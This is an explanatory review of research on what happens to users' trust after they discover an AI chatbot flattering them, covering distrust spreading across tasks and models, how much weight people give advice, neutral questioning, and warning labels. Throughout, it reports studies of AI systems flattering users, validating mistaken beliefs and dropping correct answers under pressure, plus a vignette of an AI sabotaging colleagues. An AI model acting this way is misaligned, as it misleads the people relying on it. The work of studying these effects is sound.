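A user who finds that ChatGPT flatters has more reason to doubt Gemini's praise than to doubt ChatGPT's arithmetic. Developers train their models in similar ways, on people's choices between answers, so the models may share the fault. Shared faults occur elsewhere in AI. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* describes research on groups of competing models, which found that some users got bad results from every model. But models also differ, and one may inflate its reviews of scientific papers while another marks them too harshly, so the user should test Gemini before deciding.

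AI companies have a commercial reason to please their customers, so a user can fairly be wary of all of them. But some may measure flattery and publish the results while others ignore it.

### Customers who feel deceived

In a series of studies, Darke and Ritchie (2007), in *The Defensive Consumer*, found that seeing one deceptive advertisement lowered people's opinion of later advertisements from both the same firm and other firms. The effect held across different regions, kinds of product and types of claim, and it hurt even firms with superior products. Ray, in *Suspicious minds*, a Florida State University news article, reports that it was still present for advertisements people saw 24 hours later.

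Darke and Ritchie call the mechanism defensive stereotyping. Being deceived reminds people of their negative beliefs about advertising and marketing in general, and they protect themselves by applying those beliefs to the next advertisement. AI users may already hold a similar stereotype if, like one of the Reddit users, they think of chatbots as another kind of social network.

The comparison with advertising is limited because most of what a chatbot tells people is not a sales pitch. Every advertiser is trying to sell something, so a person who becomes warier of all advertisements is partly right and loses little, while people who reject everything a chatbot tells them lose more.

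Distrust may spread even without a lie. Darke, Ashworth and Main (2010) found in *Great expectations and broken promises* that the distrust that followed when a product fell short of expectations carried over to unrelated products and companies. A user who regards an AI's flattery as a malfunction rather than a lie could therefore still become warier of other AI products because this one disappointed them.

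In a related experiment on flattery, Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke had sales clerks serve 102 students buying sunglasses at a kiosk. Lorraine Chan's *Christmas Clerks Beware* (2006) reports that some clerks told the customer before the purchase that the sunglasses were great and suited them. Others gave the same compliments after the purchase, when they no longer had a sale to make, and a third group chatted without flattering anyone. The students then rated how trustworthy the clerk was, and they distrusted the flattering clerks even when the compliments came after they had paid.

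The researchers regard this as a case of the sinister attribution error, a tendency to see bad motives where there are none. The term comes from *The Sinister Attribution Error* (Kramer, 1994), which traced such suspicion to people feeling self-conscious or under scrutiny. *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (Main, 2005) found that people who only read about a purchase took some account of when the compliment came, though they were still too suspicious of late compliments. Real shoppers responded mainly to whether the clerk had flattered them at all. In another experiment, criticism before the praise made shoppers only slightly more favourable.

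How much of this was an error is debatable. A clerk who flatters a customer after the sale may want to prevent a return or win the next sale, or may flatter everyone out of habit. If it is habit, the customer can still learn from the compliment that the clerk's praise is worth little. An AI's praise has the same weakness even when the AI gains nothing from a particular compliment.

People are also wary of sales clerks to begin with. Lorraine Chan cites a 2003 survey in which only 10% of consumers expressed any trust in sales agents. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, often described sycophantic models as objective or fair. They had more trust to lose, and the sunglasses experiment can't show how people react when they learn that a source they had considered impartial was flattering them.

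### Machines that make visible mistakes

People can lose trust in a machine after seeing it fail, even without suspecting a motive. Researchers call the neglect of a useful machine disuse. In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students search pictures of terrain for a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance even when they weren't warranted.

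In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described a similar reaction as algorithm aversion. Their participants bet on forecasts from either a statistical model or a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the person. An account of algorithm aversion in The Living Library, an online research digest, lists five causes, including a harsher reaction to an algorithm's mistake than to a human one.

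In both cases, people turned away from a machine on the task where they had seen it fail. In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), Keller and Rice tested whether distrust also spreads to other machines used alongside the one that failed. Their participants flew a simulated drone while checking two gauges for faults. Each gauge had its own automated aid, which was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. When one aid was unreliable, participants trusted the other less, even if it was perfect. Keller and Rice called this system-wide trust, because participants treated the two aids as one system. With component-specific trust, they would have judged each aid on its own record.

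The sample was small, and the faulty aid made up half of the system. In later experiments, it made up a smaller share. One used four gauges, and *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight, with one aid that was 70% reliable and seven that never failed. Distrust still spread to the perfect aids, and it spread further when the faulty aid raised false alarms than when it missed real faults.

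Distrust can also spread between devices that have almost nothing in common. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, asked 94 people to imagine a flight. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake reported less trust in the masks and also in other devices, such as the autopilot, the landing gear and the seat screens. A second study, with 120 people and a rental car whose fuel warning light was faulty, gave a similar result. Age, income and familiarity with automation did not predict who would lose trust in the working devices. The only predictor was how negatively people said they feel when automated devices fail, which accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Participants only imagined the failures, so the results show what people expect to feel.

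Distrust may spread less when each part of a system has its own voice. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022), 82 students used a simulated smart home to set the lights in four rooms. The automation worked perfectly in the first half of the experiment, but in the second half it worked only 60% of the time in one of the rooms. For students who had a single voice assistant for the whole house, the fault changed their trust in the automation for every room. Students who had a differently named and voiced assistant for each room lost trust only in the faulty one.

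A chatbot that reviews essays, checks sums and explains contracts under one name resembles the house with a single assistant. But the students were more selective in what they did than in what they reported. Whether they had one assistant or four, they used only the faulty automation less. Similarly, a user who says they no longer trust ChatGPT may keep asking it for recipes.

### One chatbot, several tasks

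*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much people's opinion of an AI carries over from one task to the next. The researchers gave 240 people ten questions in each of three tasks, in varying order, with help from what appeared to be the same AI. They had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

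People who rated the AI 10 points more accurate at the end of one task started the next task expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. If the same held for flattery, a user who cut their rating of an AI's feedback by 30 points would expect the AI to be about 9 to 13 points less accurate at something else. That drop is substantial, but much smaller than the drop in their rating of its feedback.

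Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict. The same AI appeared to be doing all three tasks, and until users have seen it attempt a new one, its record on the others is some evidence of how good it is. The carry-over becomes a mistake if it persists after users have better evidence.

Distrust that spreads beyond the praise may well persist for a while. Within each task, participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied they should. This suggests that distrust can be slow both to form and to fade, and it fits poorly with the idea that people abandon a machine after a few mistakes. Participants also saw the correct answer every time, whereas users who never learn whether the AI was right have little chance to correct an unfair suspicion.

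An AI's reputation may suffer more when it fails at something humans find easy. People infer too much from such failures, according to a study abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024). When GPT-4o praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick, which almost anyone can see is a poor business idea, a user could easily have concluded that the model was stupid in general. But a model can make that mistake and still be good at tasks most people find hard.

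### From one AI to all of them

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether people blame AIs in general for what one AI does. In the first experiment, roughly 720 people read about an assistant at work, either a chatbot or a human. In some versions, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues suffered as a result. In others, it installed ordinary software. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely such assistants in general were to behave immorally.

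The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about all AIs and all humans.

| Group rated | After ordinary conduct | After wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

When one assistant did wrong, people thought less of assistants of the same kind, with no significant difference between AI and human assistants. When people were asked about AIs or humans in general, the wrongdoing damaged the reputation of AIs but barely changed that of humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that this is because people see AIs as more alike than humans. They also cite 13 earlier experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which people generalised more from an AI's failure than from a human's.

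"Double standard" is a harsh description of this result. Even after reading about the malicious AI, participants thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to behave immorally. They already knew a great deal about humans and probably much less about AIs, so a single case should shift their opinion of AIs more. Deliberate sabotage in a story is also much more serious than inflated praise.

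Work on AI performance points the same way. According to Biswas and colleagues, *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. The proposed explanation is that people lose faith in what humans and AI can achieve together.

But flattery does not always have this effect. Carro's participants, who could blame a customised version, seldom came to distrust all chatbots. Participants in Smith and colleagues' experiment did lose trust in AI assistants generally, but only after a chatbot had tried to harm them. Distrust probably spreads more easily when people think they have met a typical AI than a defective or malicious one. If so, discovering flattery in a popular assistant is more likely to damage AI's reputation than discovering it in an obscure one.

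### People who limit their distrust

People who encounter AI errors often become cautious about AI without rejecting it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland or Austria, about the false statements that chatbots present as fact. Of those who used chatbots, 49% said their trust was unchanged, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Many said their trust depended on what was at stake. One person trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake didn't matter, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be right. Half of the users said they checked chatbots' answers selectively, 38% always and 11% never.

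Ryser and colleagues conclude that such errors lead people to adjust their trust to the context rather than distrust everything. The quotations support this better than the percentages. Only 68% of the users said they had come across a false statement themselves, so some of those whose trust was unchanged may never have noticed an error. People who had given up on chatbots would also have been less likely to answer a survey about using them, and nobody observed what the participants did.

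A few participants lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a false statement. Their experience is the closest in the study to discovering flattery. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and wondered whether to stop using it. Participants who had known about the problem longer described a more gradual change. Blanket distrust may be more common just after a surprise than later, but a survey taken at one time can't establish that.

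Flattery might spread more distrust than factual errors do, partly because it can look like deceit, which is harder to forgive than an apparent accident such as a wrong date. Users can also limit their distrust of facts by looking up the ones that matter, but they can't look up whether their novel is gripping. Adjusting their trust to the stakes won't protect them either, because signs of what a user hopes to hear invite flattery, and people often give more of those signs when a project matters to them.

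The experiments with gauges suggest the opposite, because missed faults spread less distrust than false alarms did, and an AI that praises a weak draft has missed a fault. People are also more likely to enjoy being flattered than being misinformed. To find out whether distrust spreads further after flattery or after a factual error, researchers would need to let some users catch an assistant flattering them and others catch it in a factual error, then compare how much each group relied on it for something else.

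### The cost of rejecting everything

The three tasks used by Biswas and colleagues give a rough idea of what blanket distrust can cost. Suppose a user who would get half of the answers right alone faces ten questions of each kind:

| What the user does | Grammar | Travel | Pictures | Expected total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the AI throughout | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Accepts the AI throughout | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
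| Uses the AI only where it is better | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 |

If this user rejects everything the AI says, they lose a quarter of the correct answers they could have had and do worse than if they had accepted everything. A more skilled user, who would get 70% right alone, scores 21 by rejecting all the AI's answers, 18 by accepting them all and 23 by choosing well. Blanket distrust therefore does the least harm to people who need the AI least. To choose well, users have to know where the AI is good, and those who can't find that out may reasonably prefer to do without it.

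How much a user loses by distrusting an AI also depends on what they were asking it for. In the worked example, the AI that praises automatically 90% of the time would criticise 69 of 1,000 drafts, 63 of them bad. A writer who ignored everything it said about drafts would miss those 63 useful warnings, but the AI would not have warned them about the other 637 bad drafts anyway. If it praised automatically only half the time, they would miss 315 useful warnings. A writer therefore loses little by ignoring an AI's verdicts on their own work when its flattery is almost constant, and may lose nothing if they have an honest human reader. Users lose more by giving up answers that flattery hardly affects, such as those that Naveed and Fain's models gave to neutral exam questions.

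Some users may keep relying on an AI they distrust. Biswas and colleagues found that people handed over more questions when they thought the AI was accurate, but also when they had little confidence in themselves. Discovering flattery can lower people's confidence in both the AI and their own judgement. Distrust of the AI is a reason to stop asking it, but people who also doubt themselves and have nobody else to turn to may keep following advice they no longer believe.

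## Discounting the praise and keeping the rest

In the example with grammar, travel and picture questions, the user did best by accepting the AI's answers only where they were better than the user's own. The closest equivalent after discovering flattery is to discount the AI's praise and agreement but keep using the rest of its output, as the Reddit user who scanned past the compliments tried to do. This works only if users can recognise which output is flattery, know roughly how far to discount it, and still have other output they can rely on.

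### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists measure reliance on advice by asking for an estimate, showing the person an adviser's estimate, and then asking for a final one. The weight of advice is the fraction of the gap that the person crosses:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a writer scores their own draft at 60 out of 100, an AI scores it at 90, and the writer settles on 70. The writer moved 10 of the 30 points toward the AI's score, so the weight they gave it is one third. The weight would have been 0 if they had stayed at 60 and 1 if they had accepted the 90.

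People tend to give advice too little weight. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students to date 15 historical events, then showed them another student's guess for each and let them revise. In a sample question, someone dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and then sees a guess of 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so averaging the two dates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5, would be almost exactly right. But students gave the advice an average weight of only 0.27, even though they earned a bonus for accuracy. Yaniv suggests that people can recall the reasons for their own estimate but don't know the adviser's. Chatbots usually supply reasons, so people may discount their advice less.

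Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies, and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People noticed whether advice was good or poor, but discounted both. They formed an opinion of each adviser quickly and lowered it more readily than they raised it, perhaps because the risk of bad advice bothers people more than the prospect of good advice attracts them. If the same holds for AI, an assistant caught flattering could lose a user's confidence in one conversation and need many honest ones to win it back.

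However, people still use advice from advisers with a poor reputation. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering more than 17,000 people. On average, people moved 48% of the way towards advisers described as good, 37% towards those described neutrally and 32% towards those described as poor. At those rates, a writer who rated their own draft 60 and received a score of 90 would end at about 71 with a neutrally described adviser and 70 with a poor one. Moving a third of the way towards a novice can be sensible, because a novice's guess still contains some information. But if an AI would have given any draft a 90, its score contains no information about this one and should get no weight. Users who discover that an AI was flattering them may therefore still give its later praise too much weight.

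### What the measure misses

A low weight of advice doesn't always mean distrust. Suppose the writer learns that the AI adds 20 points to every score. They can treat the 90 as a 70 and again move a third of the way toward it, from 60 to about 63. The weight measured against the original 90 has fallen from 0.33 to 0.11, although the writer trusts the corrected score as much as they trusted the original one.

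The measure also fails when the AI agrees with the writer. If both say 80, the formula is undefined because there is no gap between their estimates. The writer may still become more confident in the 80. Experiments in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* found that advice matching a person's first opinion can make overconfidence worse. Researchers studying flattery therefore need to measure confidence as well as changes in the estimate.

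*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that an average weight can hide a mixture of strategies. An average of one third could mean that everyone moved a third of the way toward the advice, or that one person in three adopted it and the others ignored it.

To detect selective discounting, researchers would have to measure how much weight people give to the AI's praise and to what it says about something unrelated, both before and after those same people discover the flattery. If they are discounting selectively, only the weight they give to the praise should fall. If both weights fall, their distrust has spread.

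### Recognising sycophancy without compliments

Compliments are easy to spot, but a chatbot can also be sycophantic by helping with the wrong problem. Bo and colleagues gave two chatbots the same analysis of each student's misconceptions, and told one of them to go along with those misconceptions. Students brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to about the same extent, but they spent much more of their time following bad advice from the sycophantic one.

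One student asked the sycophantic chatbot a question based on a misconception, received irrelevant code, and spent several turns trying to make it run. Ignoring the compliments would not have helped, because the student had taken the chatbot's agreement as a sign of being on the right track.

Nobody had warned these students about sycophancy. A user who has discovered it will probably check the AI's answers more carefully, but that may not be enough if they don't know the subject. One student said that wrong answers are easy to spot in a field you know well, but that they couldn't tell in this task. If that is true of users generally, selective discounting is easiest on the subjects where they least need an AI.

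Experience with chatbots may offer some protection against sycophancy. Students who used chatbots often had their beliefs harmed less by it, although they were no more likely to notice it. This finding is tentative because the study had only 24 students.

### Whether the other answers stay reliable

Some tests suggest that a sycophantic AI keeps its knowledge but gives worse answers when users reveal what they believe. Naveed and Fain's four versions did equally well on neutral exam questions. Bo and colleagues' two chatbots were about equally accurate when a question contained no misconception, and scored 82% and 80% on a test of college computer science.

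Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found wider damage in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the Nature version of the research on warm models described near the start. The researchers took real conversations with AIs, rewrote the AIs' replies to sound warmer, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on them. They then compared each model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The warm models fell furthest behind the originals when users stated a false belief or said they were sad. But their error rate was also 7.4 percentage points higher when users asked a plain question and revealed nothing about themselves.

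A user who ignores a warm model's kind words still gets its extra mistakes. Standard tests may not reveal these mistakes, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The equal exam scores Naveed and Fain reported are therefore less reassuring than they seem.

Retraining alone did not cause the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. However, the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth, and a friendly tone is not the same as flattery. The warm models still answered most plain questions correctly, so users who gave up on them entirely would lose many correct answers.

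### Sycophantic advice that still helped

The best evidence that people keep the rest of an AI's output comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions, drawn from 30 kinds, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how much tax someone owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after chatting for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The suggested opening message told the chatbot which way they leaned.

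The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it tended to flatter people in all 30 kinds of decision. But it also raised opposing points. When one participant was leaning towards taking on many tedious counting jobs, the chatbot agreed that this could increase their earnings, then warned that repetitive work can feel longer than expected.

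Among people who decided alone, those leaning in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. It also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the gap barely narrowed. This chatbot made people more certain of their answers than the ordinary one did but apparently reduced their errors less, so their confidence was a poor guide to which chatbot had helped them more.

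Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people may know how to decode an AI's agreeable manner, much as an employer discounts top grades from a school where everyone gets them. The experiment doesn't establish this kind of selective discounting. Participants who named flattery or sycophancy as a drawback of AI were moved as much as the others. More than a third of the chatbot's points opposed the user's leaning, and some of these were probably new to the user, so a simpler explanation is that people benefited from them without discounting anything.

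Ibrahim and colleagues compared warm models with less warm ones, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic AI with no AI. Their results are compatible because sycophancy can make an assistant worse and still leave it better than no assistant.

It is less clear whether this applies to a novelist asking about their own book. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may have stronger effects when a person's ego or identity is at stake, and the AI didn't judge anything participants had made in any of their tasks. Moving away from a first leaning also isn't always an improvement, especially when the decision depends on personal taste.

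### Skipping the compliments

Skipping the compliments probably removes the least influential part of the sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann compared three features of the chatbots' replies: flattery, agreement, and the share of arguments on the user's side. The share of arguments best predicted how far the chatbot moved people away from their leanings, and flattery predicted it worst. This comparison can't prove which feature caused the effect, but it suggests that a user who skips "What a brilliant plan!" and then reads five arguments for the plan has avoided little of the sycophancy's influence.

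A better habit is to discount the supporting arguments too, and to pay particular attention to objections the AI raises without being asked. In the worked example, unprompted criticism from a flattering AI was as informative as criticism from an honest reviewer.

### Asking neutral questions

Users can also avoid revealing the answer they want. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then reworded each as statements, some plain and some beginning with phrases such as "I believe" or "I am convinced". A summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also titled *Ask Don't Tell*, gives results for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Answers to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while answers to statements scored about 24 percentage points higher. Answers were also more sycophantic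 when the user sounded more certain.

Telling a model to turn the user's statement into a question before answering also reduced sycophancy, and worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. The reduction was largest when a separate model did the rewording. Users can do the rewording themselves by asking "Should someone in this position quit?" instead of saying "I think I should quit."

The researchers tested only single messages that they wrote themselves, on matters without a clear factual answer. In a long conversation, the user's earlier messages may already show what they hope to hear, so a neutral question will probably work better in a new conversation with no stored profile of the user.

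Requests for feedback need more care, because a question such as "What do you think?" can invite praise, as it did in Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests. Leaving out who wrote the work may help more. In Naveed and Fain's tests, users who claimed authorship got warmer feedback. When users said they had not written the work, the default version's feedback was warmer than neutral feedback in 45.6% of comparisons that weren't ties, close to an even split.

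### Asking for harsh criticism

Some users tell the AI to be brutal. The criticism they get may be as uninformative as automatic praise, because the AI may be giving them what they asked for in both cases.

Suppose the AI in the worked example is told to be harsh, and so criticises 90% of drafts automatically and judges the rest honestly. Out of 1,000 drafts, it would criticise 276 of the 300 good ones and 693 of the 700 bad ones. Its criticism should therefore lower the writer's estimate of the probability that the draft is good only from 0.30 to 0.28, whereas unprompted criticism should lower it to 0.09. Praise would now be more informative than criticism, because the AI would praise only 24 good drafts and 7 bad ones. It should raise the writer's estimate to 0.77, as much as praise from an honest reviewer would.

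Naveed and Fain's feedback tests came close to checking this. When a user said "I really dislike" the work, the default version's feedback became harsher in 97.8% of comparisons that weren't ties, and even the accuracy-first version's did in 92.9%. The work was the same each time, so the extra harshness wasn't evidence of its quality.

Expressing dislike isn't quite the same as requesting criticism, though, and the feedback may still have been harsher about bad work than about good work. To test this directly, researchers could ask an AI for harsh criticism of work whose quality they already knew, and see whether it criticized the good work less harshly. Naveed and Fain did not report such a comparison.

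When a writer asks an AI for criticism, the response is probably more useful as a list of possible faults than as a verdict on the draft. If the AI claims that chapter three contradicts chapter one, the writer can check. But almost every draft has some faults, so confirming several of them doesn't show that the draft is bad.

More critical feedback also doesn't guarantee better work. In Naveed and Fain's email experiment, people who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words when they revised, while those who used the mildly agreeable version added about 7. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly, but the emails were short and an AI graded them, so real differences could have gone unnoticed.

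Asking "Are you sure?" may push an AI away from a correct answer. In a test of this kind of challenge, Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version made an incorrect change 4.2% of the time, and the most agreeable version did so 15.4% of the time.

### Getting a second opinion

A second AI may also favor the user's view. Conlon and Schwardmann took the opening messages from their experiment, which stated the user's leaning, and sent them to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, every model gave more considerations supporting that leaning than opposing it. A user who tells a second AI which answer they prefer will probably get a favorable response again.

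Agreement between flattering AIs is weak evidence even if each judges independently. In the worked example, one compliment raised the writer's belief from 0.30 to 0.32. A compliment from a second such AI should raise it to 0.33, and compliments from ten in all only to 0.47, whereas praise from one honest reviewer would justify 0.77. Real models are trained similarly, so their compliments probably add even less.

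A second AI is more useful if the writer asks it a neutral question in a new conversation and it identifies, unprompted, a fault the writer can check. For an overall verdict, a knowledgeable person with no reason to please the writer is probably a better choice.

### Accepting an AI that disagrees

Users can also give an AI standing instructions to disagree with them when they are wrong. Naveed and Fain in effect tested this with their accuracy-first version, which was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave new evidence or a good reason. Under pressure to accept a wrong answer, it did much better than the default version, which finished with the right answer only 59.6% of the time. It still tended to give warmer feedback when users said they liked the work (in 65.2% of comparisons that weren't ties), but much less often than the default version did.

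Users may not enjoy an AI that has been told to challenge them. The instructions also told this version to be respectful, but people who discussed policy questions with it rated its respectfulness at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the most agreeable version. They rated their satisfaction at 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the default. These participants had not asked to be challenged. Someone who has discovered flattery and written the instructions themselves might welcome the disagreement, but the study doesn't test that.

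Even a correct objection helps only if the user accepts it. One student in Bo and colleagues' study insisted that a model couldn't be overfitting (learning its training examples too closely to do well on new ones) because it used only six pieces of information about each case. The corrective chatbot said directly that this was wrong. The student dismissed the correction, didn't make the suggested changes, and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed. This reaction wasn't typical. On average, students who started with wrong beliefs moved towards the right answer after using the corrective chatbot, but not after using the sycophantic one.

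## Whether warnings about flattery work

Users who notice that an AI is flattering them can reword their questions or tell it to disagree with them, but many users don't notice. A company could warn all users, before or during a conversation, that its AI may flatter them. To be useful, the warning must change how people judge their own work or conduct, not only what they think of the AI.

### A label above the chat

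Lujain Ibrahim, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested these warnings most directly in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They analysed answers from 2,610 people who had been in a dispute like one of four they described, such as a dispute over excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Each person discussed their dispute for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the person's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable.

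Everyone talked to the same sycophantic model, and only the banner above the chat differed:

- One group saw no banner.
- One saw "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- One read that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- One saw that same warning, plus a sentence saying that such behaviour had been shown to have "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being."

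Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said how right they had been and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The table shows how far each label group's average differed from that of the group with no label, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | AI label | Sycophancy label | Sycophancy label with harms |
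|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

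The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything. Both sycophancy labels lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but only slightly. The largest effect was −0.18, on moral trust. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person who saw that label would report less moral trust than a random person who saw no label only about 55% of the time. Neither sycophancy label made people feel significantly less understood, validated or cared for, and neither had a statistically significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

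Some of the lower ratings may not reflect a real change of opinion. Throughout the conversation, participants saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them when they were wrong. They then rated how objective the chatbot was, and some may have repeated the warning without applying it to their own dispute.

### What the confidence intervals leave open

The researchers decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect of interest, and recruited enough people to detect an effect of that size. They would conclude that a label made no meaningful difference to people's judgement of their dispute only if even the most favourable end of the confidence interval fell short of 0.15.

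Based on the published intervals, the sycophancy label doesn't meet this rule on either outcome. It may have made people feel less in the right by as much as 0.19 and more willing to make amends by as much as 0.17. The label that also listed harms meets the rule for making amends (largest plausible benefit 0.09) but not for feeling in the right (0.20). The experiment therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. The data support the researchers' statement that the labels did not "reliably" reduce sycophancy's influence, but don't establish their claim elsewhere that no label reduced it.

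The gap between what people said about the AI and how much it influenced them is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. The label with harms lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and the feeling of being in the right by 0.09. Only the first drop is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. There is better evidence of a gap for willingness to make amends, which the same label left almost unchanged even though it lowered moral trust by 0.16.

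The study also couldn't measure how much the sycophancy had influenced people, because no group talked to a neutral chatbot or used no chatbot at all. The earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues found a sizeable effect, but it compared the sycophantic model with a disapproving one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a supplementary experiment with 1,099 participants that used a neutral AI for comparison. One conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone else is not the same as feeling in the right, but if one conversation has only a small effect, even a perfect label could correct very little.

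Labels might still protect people by keeping them away from the chatbot. In a parallel case involving false news, Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, tested inoculation, which warns people about false information and refutes it in advance. Inoculation made people less likely to choose unreliable sources but did not neutralise the misinformation. If people who say they are less likely to return to a sycophantic chatbot do use it less, a label could reduce how much flattery they receive over several months, a benefit that an experiment with a single conversation can't detect.

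### A short warning that halved persuasion

A brief warning had a clearer effect in a study of political persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. In the first, participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, participants discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The AI had instructions to change their minds. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can present only one side of an issue, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate.

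Participants gave their views before and after the conversation, mostly on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had read no warning moved about 8 points towards the AI's position on average. The warnings cut this movement by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). Some warned participants may have been reluctant to admit that the AI had swayed them. But in the first experiment, the measure also included a choice of which charity should receive $100, so it did not depend entirely on stated opinions.

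Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced movement in people's answers by nearly half, but that was a reduction of about 2 points out of 100. If the answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect would be 0.08 standard deviations, the same size as the sycophancy label's effect on feeling in the right. Orchinik and Rand could detect a smaller change because they had asked everyone the same questions beforehand and could allow for people's starting views, whereas the label experiment measured judgements only after the conversation. The two studies may therefore disagree less than their reported results suggest.

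The two studies' findings on trust are also compatible. Orchinik and Rand measured trust in generative AI in general and found a fall of 0.83 points out of 100, too small to distinguish from no change. The label experiment measured trust in the chatbot people had just used. A good warning could well make people warier of one chatbot's opinions without lowering their trust in AI generally.

However, people who are less persuaded aren't necessarily more accurate. Orchinik and Rand note that the political questions they chose typically have reasonable arguments on both sides. People whose views shifted half as much may have been resisting manipulation, ignoring good arguments, or both.

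### Lessons that make people reject good advice

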